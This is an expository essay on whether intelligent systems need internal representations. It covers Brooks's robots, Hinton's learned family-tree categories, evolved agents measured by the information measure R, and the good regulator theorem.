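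Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, deny that having a body, or moving it, makes the difference. They see no reason in principle why choosing a movement should differ from choosing an action in a more abstract space, such as language. A robot can learn about cause and effect by pushing things and seeing what happens, but a program without a body could learn the same from a large enough set of suitable observations, though the robot may learn faster. In both cases, engineers decide in advance what the machine can sense and do.

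Beaulieu and Kriegman do think embodiment could mean something more demanding, where a system helps form and maintain its own body and can acquire abilities that nobody designed. In their best example, which is decades old, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution and supplied energy only to the parts of the system whose threads showed some sensitivity to sound. The system grew a sound sensor out of components that initially had no set function. An image classifier, by contrast, won't develop a sense of temperature, even if that would help it classify images. They say that by this standard, a program that can't move might be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

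Oren Etzioni had made a more practical case against robots in his reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*. He argued that researchers can study complete agents in real environments by using operating systems or databases, where experiments are cheaper and require less specialist skill. Brooks's slogan applies there too, since a program that lists the files in a folder before every action, and stores no list, uses its world as its own model. The case for doing without representations therefore depends on whether the agent can look up what it needs when it acts, not on whether it has a body.

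### Representation-hungry problems

The best-known reply to the movement rests on that condition. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio observed that in the movement's favourite examples, the thing a system responds to is always present. The obstacle is in front of Allen while Allen avoids it, and the engine's speed acts on the governor without interruption. It would be surprising if such systems needed a stand-in for something that constantly affects them, so their success is weak evidence about other kinds of task. Clark and Toribio described two such kinds, which they called representation-hungry.

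One challenge to this view is explaining how people reason about things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible. Someone who decides not to cross a frozen lake because the ice might break is responding to an accident that hasn't happened and may never happen. The accident can't act on the person's senses, so something in the person has to stand in for it and guide behaviour.

The other is responding to properties that have no consistent physical appearance. A banknote, a ring and a signed contract are all valuable but don't look alike, while a forged banknote looks almost exactly like a real one. To sort valuable things from worthless ones, a system has to treat very different inputs as the same and very similar inputs as different. Clark and Toribio argued that a system can do this only if its inner states group the inputs by the abstract property, and they saw no reason not to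 call such states representations.

Clark and Toribio thought the inner states could be patterns in a neural network, with no resemblance to words or logical formulas, so they weren't defending Cyc. They also thought systems could be more or less representational. They suspected that their opponents had mistaken good arguments against explicit symbols for arguments against representations in general.

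Some defenders answer that people often handle absent things by arranging their surroundings. A cook who lays out the ingredients in order can see which step comes next instead of having to remember it. This reduces the number of problems that seem to require internal representations, but someone still had to think of the dish before the ingredients were on the table. Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld proposed in 2018 that planning and imagining are skilled activities, extended over time, in which people respond to possibilities for action that their surroundings and shared practices offer. That may well describe how an architect works with sketches and models, but it is less clear how it explains a person lying in the dark and working out what to say tomorrow.

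Another answer is that past experience can change a creature so that it later acts appropriately, without leaving behind anything that describes the past. Yet if Allen's estimate of how far it had travelled counts as an internal representation, such a change may well count as one by the same standard. Defenders of this answer reject the further claim that the change has content. Hutto and Myin do accept content in thinking that depends on language, which includes the thinking involved in many of the problems that seem most to need representations.

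Neither side could settle the question with examples alone. Randall Beer and others have since evolved simulated agents to see which tasks the agents can master without measurable representations. Theorists have also tried to prove mathematically that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model.

### Subsumption robots after 1991

Brooks himself had asked how many layers a designer could add before their interactions became unmanageable, and how complex behaviour could become without central representations. His laboratory soon tested the second limit. Around 1990 his student Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that followed walls and recognised landmarks such as corridors. Toto stored each landmark in a separate small behaviour module and linked the modules of neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, the module for that place sent a signal through the links, which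 the robot used to find its way there. The linked modules formed a map, although Toto had no central map for a planner to consult.

Other groups kept fast reactive layers for jobs like avoiding collisions and put planning software on top. By the late 1990s this was a common way to build a mobile robot. Roboticists also developed methods for a robot to build a map while estimating its position on it, revising both with every new sensor reading. These revisions address much of Brooks's complaint that models become outdated, but the map is still the kind of internal model he had hoped to avoid.

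The most familiar descendant of Brooks's approach is probably the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner released in 2002 by iRobot, a company he had co-founded. Early models had no map. They drove in spirals, followed walls and turned away when they hit something, and eventually covered most of the floor. In 2015 iRobot added a camera and software that mapped the home, so the robot could clean in rows and, after recharging, resume where it had left off. Later models can clean only the kitchen if the owner first marks it on the map.

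## The view that a machine must form its own representations

In his 2016 essay *The four types of AI*, Arend Hintze, one of the researchers behind the measure R, writes that Rodney Brooks built robots without world models because people are not very good at programming such models. Hintze agrees that this is difficult, but proposes to make up for human shortcomings by "letting the machines build their own representations".

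The essay sorts machines by what they represent. Reactive machines represent nothing beyond the present. They respond to the same situation the same way every time, which Hintze counts as an advantage in a car. Machines with limited memory keep track of a few things for a short while, such as the speed of nearby traffic. More advanced machines would represent what other agents think and feel, and the most advanced would represent themselves. Hintze equates this last ability with consciousness, but a phone keeps an estimate of how worn its battery is, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. His case for self-made representations doesn't depend on that claim, because it concerns what machines can do.

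### The argument and its gaps

Marstaller and colleagues, who include Hintze, make the same case in the introduction to their study of evolved networks. They argue that complex behaviour needs internal models, and that because people are poor at writing these models, a machine capable of complex behaviour should get them through evolution or learning.

To support the claim that complex behaviour needs internal models, they observe that Brooks's approach seemed to have stalled after twenty years, and that robots without representations could handle only problems that aren't representation-hungry. This is fairly weak evidence that such models are needed, since a line of research can also stall because people lose interest in it. They are more careful in their abstract, where they say it is unclear whether representations are necessary for intelligent behaviour, and argue that we should expect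 adaptation to produce them.

The claim that people are poor at writing models is empirical, and better tools could make it less true. For common sense, Cyc is good evidence that the claim holds. Marstaller and colleagues add that Brooks's method has a similar problem, because each new layer is harder to add than the last. But some small worlds are easy to model. The rules of chess fit on a page, and IBM's programmers gave Deep Blue a complete model of the game, which it used to work out positions several moves ahead. Hintze classes Deep Blue as a reactive machine because it ignores past moves, but the future positions it considered weren't on the board either.

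Even if all the premises are true, it doesn't follow that a machine must form the model it needs. Engineers can copy the weights of a trained network into a new robot, which then has all the original's representations without having formed any of them. The argument therefore shows at most that a capable machine's representations must have come from learning or evolution at some point, perhaps in a different machine.

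A stronger conclusion also requires the premise that the world keeps changing. Marstaller and colleagues come close to this premise when they say that evolved representations can be readjusted if new stimuli contradict current assumptions. Even in a changing world, a robot with a copied map may only have to change an entry in a format that people designed, as many mapping robots do. A machine has to form its own new categories only when the world changes in a way its designers didn't foresee.

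Hintze's 2016 description of intelligent machines is now out of date. He said that game-playing systems couldn't easily be applied to other situations, and that self-driving cars added passing observations to representations that people had programmed. By contrast, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality", from writing poetry to solving physics problems. This generality came from machine learning and deep learning, which Hintze had called "the boring kind of AI" to distinguish them from his own evolutionary methods.

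### Categories that nobody wrote in

Before the 1980s, neural networks often had a layer of feature detectors between input and output, but people set these detectors by hand. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that training could create them. The task specifies what the input and output units should do, but not what the hidden units between them should do, so the learning procedure has to determine what the hidden units represent.

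One of their networks, which had two hidden units, learned to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, it had developed a pattern of weights that nobody had specified. Each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign at mirrored positions, and the three sizes were roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. With these weights, each of the eight patterns on one half of the row contributes a different total, and only the mirror image on the other half cancels it. An asymmetrical row switches on one of the hidden units, which switches off the output.

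A second network, which *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* describes in more detail, came closer to forming concepts. Geoffrey Hinton trained it on facts about two twelve-person families, one English and one Italian. The two family trees had the same shape, so each English person had an Italian counterpart. Given a person and one of twelve relationships, the network had to switch on the output unit for each correct relative. For Colin and "has aunt", it had to switch on two units, because Colin has two aunts.

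Hinton deliberately removed any clues to what the people had in common. Each person had a separate input unit and a separate output unit, so Colin's code was no more like his sister's than like an Italian grandfather's. The 24 input units for people led to just six units, too few for one unit per person, and the 12 for relationships led to another six. The signals then passed through a layer of 12 units and a layer of six to the 24 output units.

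The trees yield 104 facts, of which Hinton used 100 for training. After 1,500 passes through those 100, he plotted the weights from the 24 people to the six units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level of activity, and another encoded the branch of the family. None of the facts mentioned generations or branches, but these categories made it easier to get the answers right. Suppose the question is who Penelope's husband is. Her nationality narrows the 24 people to 12, and her generation narrows those to four. The word "husband" leaves the two men, and her branch leaves Christopher.

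None of the six units encoded whether a person was male or female, which Hinton called "initially surprising". He explained that every relationship in the data fixed the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman no matter whose aunt she is, so knowing the sex of the person in the question didn't help. One of the units for relationships did encode the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that including "spouse" among the relationships would have created more pressure to encode the sex of the person in the question too. The network's categories thus depended on which distinctions helped with its task, and weren't simply the ones people find most obvious.

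Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four facts he had left out of training. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight test questions are a very small sample, and real families are less tidy than these. But the network couldn't have succeeded by learning which people tend to appear together, because it had never seen the person in a test question paired with the correct answer, only with other people.

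Like a network that labels still images, this one would score zero on the measure R, because R doesn't count what it learned about the families, which is stored in its weights. The network shows that training can create categories, but not that a network will keep track of something it can no longer sense. Hinton suggested that one can list the people for whom a unit is active, instead of saying that its activity means a person is old. This avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means.

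### How selection can favour representations

An evolutionary algorithm selects agents only by a score for their behaviour, and many different circuits can produce the same behaviour. It is therefore puzzling that selection would favour a circuit that represents the world over one that gets the same score without representing it. Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2015), in *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation*, propose that selection favours representation when agents have to learn.

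They define a behaviour B as a mapping from stimuli S to responses R, and learning B′ as a mapping that takes a stimulus and the current behaviour and gives a new behaviour:

B : S → R

B′ : (S, B) → B

Suppose an animal lives on a grid of 100 squares with one berry bush. One brain stores a separate move for each square. Another stores the bush's location and a rule for walking towards it. Both lead the animal to the berries, so selection on behaviour alone does not favour the second, which may even use more energy. Now suppose the bush dies each winter and another grows somewhere else. An animal with the first brain may have to relearn dozens of moves, while one with the second has to update only one location. Selection for fast learning will therefore favour the second brain, even though selection still acts only on behaviour.

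A small change in the world can require many changes in behaviour. If part of the brain corresponds to the part of the world that changed, a small change in the brain can produce all of them. Arnold and colleagues compare this to programming. A programmer who knows that the data and the computer will never change can take shortcuts to make the program fast, but one who expects to modify it later will accept a somewhat slower program with a clearer structure.

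This argument doesn't prove that an agent must form representations. Arnold and colleagues say that learning without them is possible in principle, though they expect it to be impractical. If the burden of maintaining representations outweighs the benefit of faster learning, evolution may not produce them. The argument also shouldn't apply to parts of the brain that learning doesn't modify.

To test the idea, they evolved neural networks that steered agents towards food. In some runs, they randomised which output signal caused which movement, so a newborn agent had to learn to control its body. In the comparison runs, the signals had fixed effects and the networks had no circuitry for learning. The networks that had to learn used fewer neurons to control behaviour and varied less between runs. They also handled the left and right halves of the visual input with mirror-image wiring, which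 the comparison networks lacked. But the agents that didn't need to learn were also unable to, so some of the difference may be due to the learning circuitry and not to selection for learning.

So far, the argument explains structure that agents are born with. Arnold and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learning to explain representations that an individual acquires, such as a map of an unfamiliar building. If agents benefit from adjusting how they learn, selection should favour learning mechanisms that pick up the structure of their current surroundings. They tested this with a maze that psychologists have long used with rats. Three routes lead to food, and the two shorter ones merge before they reach it. An animal that finds the shortest route blocked before the junction should take the middle one, but if the block is beyond the junction, only the longest route will reach the food.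 An animal that has only memorised a sequence of turns can't tell which route to take next without trying them.

The evolved networks solved the maze by storing its layout in their connections or activity. The experimenters had helped by providing grids of neurons inspired by the hippocampus, a brain region that rats use for navigation.

In a third experiment, the experimenters provided no such structure. An agent had to predict a partner's actions, which depended partly on the partner's "mental state", a short string of bits that the agent couldn't see. This is a very simple version of the ability to represent other minds that Hintze's essay describes. When the string changed frequently, one bit at a time, small sets of connections in the evolved networks came to encode individual bits, which the experimenters could read and even alter. When the string stayed the same throughout an interaction,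 the networks still learned to predict the partner but didn't clearly encode individual bits. This is better evidence for the theory, because both groups had to learn. It also shows that agents can learn to predict something without representing its parts separately, at least when those parts don't change.

Arnold and colleagues use "representation" more strictly than Hinton does. They look for parts of a system that each stand for something specific, and say that networks generally lack such parts. A distributed code might not meet this standard, even if it carried as much information about the world.

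### Sutton, Silver and LeCun

Hintze wants machines to form their own representations because people are bad at writing them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions), thinks researchers should stop writing them even when doing so works. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers build in human knowledge because they plan as if computing power were fixed, but that it keeps getting cheaper and general methods that can use more of it eventually perform better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

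*The Bitter Lesson* argues that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. It also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, and that researchers shouldn't build in even simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries. They should build only methods for discovering such things. Sutton wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered." This is mostly a claim about which research strategy works best, and it rests on the historical record. It doesn't rule out an intelligent hand-written system, if anyone could build one.

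Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay extends this argument to the data an agent learns from. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, a program that beat top human players at Go. Silver and Sutton expect a new generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of from text and examples that people produced. One of their reasons is that an agent that learns to reason by imitating people may also learn their mistakes. If it had learned from the thinkers of a thousand years ago, it might have explained physical events in religious terms. It would have to make predictions, act and observe what happened to find out that its teachers were wrong.

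Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, agrees that machines must learn their own models but puts less weight on rewards. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a machine that would learn how the world works largely by watching it, then use this world model to predict the results of possible actions. The model would make its predictions in an abstract representation it had learned, rather than predict every detail of what a camera will see. A model of traffic could then predict that a car will turn without predicting how the leaves on the trees will move. LeCun has argued for years that training on text alone won't produce human-level intelligence.

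Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, is more open to the idea that language models have learned something of the kind. Text is full of events, actions and consequences. Information about what happens to glass helps a model predict the next word after "She dropped the glass on the stone floor and it". The ability to infer an action from its result helps it continue "The glass was in pieces because she had". Zhu suggests that predicting words may therefore give a model implicit representations of the world, which training through interaction can strengthen. Zhu also defines a world model as a *learned* representation, so world models have to be learned by definition, and the chess rules in Deep Blue don't count as one.

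Sutton is more sceptical about language models. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he showed an audience in Singapore a video of a baby examining its toys, and said that language models still can't generate new knowledge through experience as people can. He thinks a truly intelligent system would need data from experience. However, the distinction between language models and systems that learn from experience has become less clear. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that reinforcement learning was used to develop both AlphaGo and the newer "reasoning" language models.

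The disagreement depends partly on what "its own representations" means. If it means categories that arose in training, language models qualify, because nobody wrote their internal categories. A model that has learned only from human text does not qualify if the representations must be based on the machine's own experience. But Hinton's network also learned only from facts that a person wrote down, and its unit for generations still arose in training. Sutton and LeCun could accept that language models form their own representations and still think that those representations, or the way the models acquire them, won't take AI far enough.

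### What people still choose

Critics can reply that no machine really forms its own representations, because people choose its goal, its data and its architecture. Hinton chose the facts, the twelve relationships and the six units that forced the people in those facts to share a code. He has said that adding "spouse" to the relationships might well have given the network another category, in which case he could have shaped its representations without directly changing any weights.

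These choices limit what a machine will learn, but making them isn't the same as writing its representations. Cyc's staff had to have the category of cats in mind to enter a rule about cats, whereas Hinton didn't need any particular category in mind for his six units, and the result surprised him. Animals don't choose their goals or surroundings either, yet hardly anyone concludes that a rat's map of a maze isn't its own. The comparison works for competence, but the fact that people set the training goal remains a difficulty for meaning.

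People who favour self-made representations disagree about how much structure to provide. LeCun's proposal specifies separate modules for perception, prediction and action, and hard-wires the machine's basic drives. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery. Arnold and colleagues would let evolution design the learning rule too, rather than have people choose a general-purpose one. People would still have to decide, at an earlier stage, how to score the agents and how their genomes can mutate.

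Researchers also choose what to look for after a machine has formed its representations. To measure what their evolved networks represented, Marstaller and colleagues described the agents' world by four yes-or-no facts, such as whether a falling block was large or small. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters. The networks never received this list, and it played no part in selection. But if a network had sorted its world by a fifth property unrelated to those four, the measurement would have missed it.

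## What evolved agents show about the need for internal representations

Simulated agents are a good way to check whether a task needs internal representations, because researchers can record everything that happens in the agent's world, sensors and network, and can rerun evolution hundreds of times. Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents on a task that seemed to require memory. They used their measure R to see whether the agents came to represent their world as their scores improved.

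### How R works

R compares two amounts of uncertainty, each measured as entropy, in bits. If a block is equally likely to move left or right, the entropy of its direction is 1 bit. Let E stand for the state of the environment, S for the sensor readings and M for the agent's internal states. Then

R = H(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment for someone who knows only the sensor readings. H(E|S,M) is the uncertainty that remains if that person also knows the internal states. The difference, R, is the information about the environment that the internal states add.

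Suppose the block has moved out of view and the sensor is blank. R then depends on what the agent has kept:

| Internal state | Uncertainty given the sensor | Uncertainty given the internal state too | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory of the direction that is always right | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A memory that is right 90 percent of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| A state that depends only on the blank sensor | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

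The 0.47 is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1. A memory that is wrong one time in ten loses almost half its information about the direction. If the sensor showed the direction, R would be 0 even with a perfect memory, because the memory would add nothing.

A memory that was always wrong would also score a full bit, because an observer who knew it was always wrong could work out the direction from it. R therefore measures how much an observer could learn from the internal states, but not whether the agent has the direction right or uses the information at all.

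Some memories are useful only when combined with current sensor readings. Suppose an agent has a left and a right sensor and remembers only which one detected the block a moment ago. Neither that memory nor the current reading alone determines the block's direction, but together they do, so R is 1 bit. For example, if the left sensor responded before and the right one responds now, the block is moving right. Hintze and colleagues report that evolved networks mostly work this way, with internal states carrying more information about the world when the sensor readings are known than on their own.

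### Catching and avoiding blocks

In the 2013 version of the experiment, each agent moved along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges joined. The agent was six squares wide and could move one square per step. Blocks fell from the top one at a time, moving down and sideways by one square per step. The agent had to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. With 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions, there were 80 trials.

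The agent had two upward-looking sensors on each side and a blind spot two squares wide between the two pairs, so it couldn't see a small block directly over the middle. The sensors could produce eight different patterns. The agent could identify the block's size from only three of them, and couldn't identify its direction from any single pattern. If only the leftmost sensor responded, the block might be arriving from the left or leaving to the left. The agent had to compare readings from at least two moments to tell which.

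Marstaller and colleagues evolved the wiring of two types of network, Markov brains and neural networks. Each agent's network had 16 nodes, of which four were sensors, two controlled movement and ten were internal. They ran evolution 200 times for each type, with 10,000 generations per run. Neither type started with an advantage, since 100,000 random networks of each type had similar scores.

The Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs. No neural network did, though the best made 77 of the 80 decisions correctly. R rose over the generations in both types, but further in the Markov brains.

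Other measurements suggest that the Markov brains came to rely on memory. Early in evolution, an agent's next movement became easier to predict from its current sensor reading, but later it became harder to predict because the internal states had more influence. In the neural networks, movements became slightly more predictable overall. Both types carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about its present state, which makes sense because working out a block's direction takes two readings. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that evolution produced a capacity to form representations, and that each agent formed its own representations as it watched a block fall.

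### The missing correlation

If representations help agents succeed, agents with higher R should score better. Among the Markov brains at the end of the 200 runs, they did, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 200 runs, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.24 and 0.04, so any positive relationship is probably very weak.

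Marstaller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that R increases with fitness during evolution "independently of the system used". This is accurate if it means that average R and average fitness both rose over the generations. But two things can rise together without one helping the other, as children's foot size and vocabulary do. Comparing runs is a better test of a connection, and it did not support one in the neural networks. The paper also mentions earlier neural networks with fixed wiring, in which R stayed roughly constant while fitness increased. These results support a link between R and success in Markov brains, but not in evolved networks generally.

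According to the paper, storing information is harder for neural networks because a neural unit can only add up its inputs and squash the total, while a logic gate can compute any function of its inputs. This may explain why the networks' R was lower, but the difficulty can't have been too severe, since one network got 96 percent of its decisions right. It would be useful to know that network's R, because a value close to zero would make the case for representations in this task much weaker. The neural networks were also still improving when the runs ended, and in a later variant of the task, 130 of 400 runs with recurrent neural networks reached a perfect score, so the 2013 failure does not apply to neural networks in general.

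The experimenters used four yes-or-no facts to represent 1,600 possible situations in the agent's world, and their choice of facts could also have affected the result. Three of the facts are the block's size, its direction, and whether it is to the left or right of the agent. The fourth, whether any sensor is responding, can't add anything to R if it refers to the present moment, because the sensors' current readings already determine it. Keeping track of how many steps remained before the block landed would add little or nothing to a network's R. The best neural networks may have relied on something of that kind, but we can't tell from this experiment.

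Even the correlation of 0.55 doesn't prove that the Markov brains needed their representations. Wiring that improves an agent's decisions for some other reason might also raise R. A more direct test would remove the information and check whether the agent starts making mistakes.

### How far agents get without memory

Marstaller and colleagues say that an agent can't master their task without memory, but they don't show the data for this. The omission matters because purely reactive agents, whose movements depend only on their current sensor readings, can do more than one might think.

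Suppose an agent stands still when its sensors are blank or respond on both sides, and otherwise steps towards the side that responds. If it reacts at once, it will catch every small block, whichever way the block moves. The block ends up over the sensors on the side it is moving towards, and the agent then keeps pace with it. The agent's position relative to the block now records the block's direction. That record is in the world, where the sensors can read it, so it doesn't count towards R. But the same rule also catches all the large blocks, so the agent gets only half of the 80 trials right. A better reactive rule might score higher, and without knowing how much higher, it's hard to say how impressive 77 out of 80 is.

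Stefano Nolfi had examined the power and limits of reactive agents in 2002, and Michel van Dartel and colleagues had studied how such agents deal with ambiguous readings in 2005. Marstaller and colleagues took several features of their block task from van Dartel's group, but doubled the height of the world to give agents more time to judge a block's direction, which helps most when an agent can remember what it has seen.

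Small changes to the task can also alter how much memory it requires. In the original version, which Randall Beer analysed in 2003 as a dynamical system, the agent had to distinguish circles from diamonds that fell straight down. Marstaller and colleagues accept that Beer's agent could predict what to do without memory. Its network settled into a stable pattern of activity for each category, and that pattern could directly make the agent stay or move away. Whether such a pattern is a representation depends on what sustains it. It would count towards R if it persisted after the object had left the sensors' view, but not if the agent's current view continuously sustained it.

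Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) made a more systematic comparison in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (animats are simulated animals). They evolved smaller Markov brains for four versions of the block task. Each agent had two sensors with a blind spot between them and at most four internal elements. They ran evolution 50 times per task, for 60,000 generations each time, and tested each agent in 128 trials.

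In the easiest version, the agents had to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide. Only the wide blocks could trigger both sensors at once, so a single reading could reveal a block's size, though not its direction. The best agent with one internal element got 118 of the 128 trials right. In another version, the blocks to avoid were two squares wide, and agents could not tell the sizes apart from a single reading. The best score with one internal element fell to 96. Some agents with two internal elements got every trial right in both versions.

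The hardest version, in which agents had to catch blocks of widths three and six and avoid widths four and five, required them to combine information from at least three earlier moments. No agent mastered it. The best got 125 trials right and had more than two internal elements, while agents with two never got more than 120. These are only the best solutions evolution found, so better ones may exist. Still, successful agents had more internal machinery when a single reading revealed less.

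Agents that evolved with impaired sensors or motors similarly developed more internal mechanisms and more tightly connected networks, which Albantakis and colleagues attribute to a greater reliance on memory. This fits Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, since the world is less useful as a model to an agent that can't see it well.

### Perfect agents with little representation

The neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis draws a different lesson from the easiest version of the task. Agents in 13 of the 50 runs became perfect at it, and some had only two internal elements. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), she points out that even the larger agents of the 2013 experiment reached an R of only about 0.6 bits. She infers that agents don't seem to need much information about the categories in their world beyond what their sensors provide.

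However, the figure of 0.6 bits is an average of R over all 200 runs of the 2013 experiment, and fewer than one in ten of those runs produced a perfect agent. We therefore can't tell from it how much her perfect agents represented.

An agent can also need a representation even when R is low. At the start of each trial, the agent has no information about which way the block will move, so it can't represent the direction yet. Suppose its memory is empty for the first eight of 20 steps and holds the correct direction for the other 12, and the sensors never reveal the direction. Over the whole trial, R would be 12/20 of a bit, or 0.6. Erasing that memory just before the agent had to move would still make it fail.

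Albantakis also describes some of the perfect agents as purely feed-forward, meaning signals pass from the sensors to the motors without any exchange between the internal elements. These agents still have memory. Albantakis and colleagues report that seven of the 13 perfect agents had brains of this type, and the example they show has two internal elements that each feed their output back into themselves, which can preserve an element's state from one step to the next. The researchers also say that even this easiest task requires memory, because an agent must compare two moments to infer a block's direction.

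A network can have memory without any loops. If one element passes each sensor reading to a second, and the second passes it to a third, the chain holds the last few readings. Albantakis says that a feed-forward network with enough elements could in principle solve any task. This may well be true, but such a network might still use internal representations to solve some tasks.

The 2017 essay makes a good case that the representations used in this task can be very small. Two on-off elements were enough for perfect performance, and that is too few to form a detailed inner picture of the world. But the essay isn't a clear counterexample to the claim that the task needs representations.

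### Whose information does R measure?

Albantakis raises a more general objection that would apply even if every agent had a high R. To calculate R, an investigator must first decide which facts about the world to count. R measures how closely those facts correlate with the agent's internal states, but not whether the correlation affects what the agent does. She argues that the information is therefore meaningful to the investigator but may not be to the agent. She makes the same complaint about the classifiers that researchers train to read facts from brain activity.

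The point about influence seems right, and it would matter more in larger networks. The ten internal nodes and two output nodes of a 2013 agent have 4,096 possible combinations of on and off, while its world has 1,600 possible situations. In principle, each situation could produce a different combination, and R would then reach its maximum even if the network did nothing with the information. A large enough network that scrambled its past inputs into a unique pattern at every step could also reach the maximum R.

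But researchers can test for influence by flipping an internal node in the middle of a trial and checking whether the agent moves as if the block were going the other way. Marstaller and colleagues describe a related procedure, forcing a node to stay on or off, though they present it as a way to find nodes that have no effect on the score. In networks this small, researchers could combine R with such interventions to find out which representations affect the agent's behavior.

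It's harder to test whether the information means anything to the agent. Albantakis addresses this with integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness based on how the parts of a system constrain one another. Its measure Φ is, roughly, the information that would be lost by cutting the system at its weakest point. Feed-forward networks have a Φ of zero because at least one part is not constrained by the rest. By this standard, the seven perfect agents with feed-forward brains were just collections of parts, while the internal elements of the other six formed a unified entity.

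All 13 agents performed the task perfectly, and Albantakis calls the two types equally intelligent if intelligence means success at the task. Her distinction between them therefore concerns meaning, not competence. It depends on integrated information theory, so anyone who rejects the theory can ignore it, and even accepting the theory gives no reason to expect the feed-forward agents to do worse at the task. She does think integrated brains have a practical advantage in complex environments, because they can perform the same task with fewer elements. In the second version of the task, 16 of the 22 agents that performed perfectly had integrated brains.

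### Rewarding agents for representing

If R tends to accompany success, one could reward it directly. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, tried this because evolution often gets stuck on the block task. Only about 10 percent of populations find a perfect solution, and the others usually stall at around 80 percent of the maximum score. This is partly because a mutation may improve an agent's memory before the agent can use it. Such a mutation doesn't affect the score, so it may disappear by chance before another mutation makes it useful.

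The researchers started with the usual score, 1.1 raised to the number of correct decisions, and multiplied it by 1 + R/Rmax, where Rmax is the theoretical maximum of R. An agent that reached this maximum would double its score, about the same gain as from seven more correct decisions.

The experiment compared bonuses for eight properties, with 128 runs for each. Five of the bonuses, including the one for R, made the agents improve faster and reach higher average scores. The most effective were for long genomes and sparse wiring, neither of which has much to do with representing the world. The benefit of rewarding R is therefore weak evidence that the agents had lacked representation in particular. But rewarding agents whose next movement was easy to predict from their current sensor reading made perfect agents rarer, as one would expect if agents that merely react do badly at the task.

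Schossau and colleagues also evolved networks to produce unpredictable sequences of zeros and ones, given only an input that alternated between 0 and 1. They expected this to require a lot of memory, but they couldn't measure R because the internal states had no environment to carry information about. So a task can require internal states without requiring internal representations.

In *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Kirkpatrick (2021) examined whether rewarding R makes agents too specialised, or so reliant on their memories that they cope badly with noisy sensors. He found neither problem. He tested agents on block sizes and blind spots that they hadn't evolved with, and wherever there was a significant difference, the agents rewarded for R did better. Rewarding R also helped when agents evolved with noisy sensors.

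Kirkpatrick's version of the task had 64 different trials, and he evolved some agents on only a small selection of them. With the bonus for R, these agents performed about as well as agents evolved on all 64. This looks like an argument for representations, since coping with unfamiliar situations is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

There are two reasons for caution, though. First, Kirkpatrick attributes the bonus's benefit to its effect on the course of evolution, not to a difference in the structure of the resulting brains. In one comparison, short feedback loops made up about 8 percent of the connections whether or not the agents received the bonus. Second, once R is part of the score, the experimenters' list of facts acts as a hint about what is worth representing. The agents still develop their own circuits, but people have supplied some of the categories, so this isn't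 a pure case of a machine finding its own.

### Needs that the designers built in

The block task needs memory because its designers gave the agent a blind spot, made the blocks fall diagonally and chose sensors that can't detect motion. If a sensor reported each block's direction, the agent would no longer have to remember where the block had been. The sensor would need a little memory of its own, though, because it would have to compare two moments to detect motion. The need for memory would have moved from the network to the sensor, and R would fall because it leaves out whatever the sensors report.

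The experiments show most convincingly that representations can arise without anyone designing them. Selection for catching and avoiding blocks was enough to give the 2013 agents brains that remembered which way a block was moving. Researchers can also vary one requirement at a time, as Albantakis and colleagues did when they changed the sizes of the blocks. But evolving more agents can't establish that every intelligent system needs representations, because evolution might always have missed a reactive solution. Ruling that out would take a mathematical proof about all possible agents.

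## What has been proved about the need for a world model

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well, from an airport's control tower to a brain, has to model that system. Until then, people had treated modelling as one option among several. The title became famous, but Conant and Ashby proved much less than it states, and theorists have since tried to prove something closer to it.

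### The good regulator theorem

For Conant and Ashby, a regulator responds to events in a system, and each event and response together produce an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at pheasants. The bird's flight is part of the event, the hunter's aim is the response, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same.

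All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If it sometimes used two responses that led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. The regulator can therefore drop all but one of its responses to each event without doing any worse, which leaves a rule that assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

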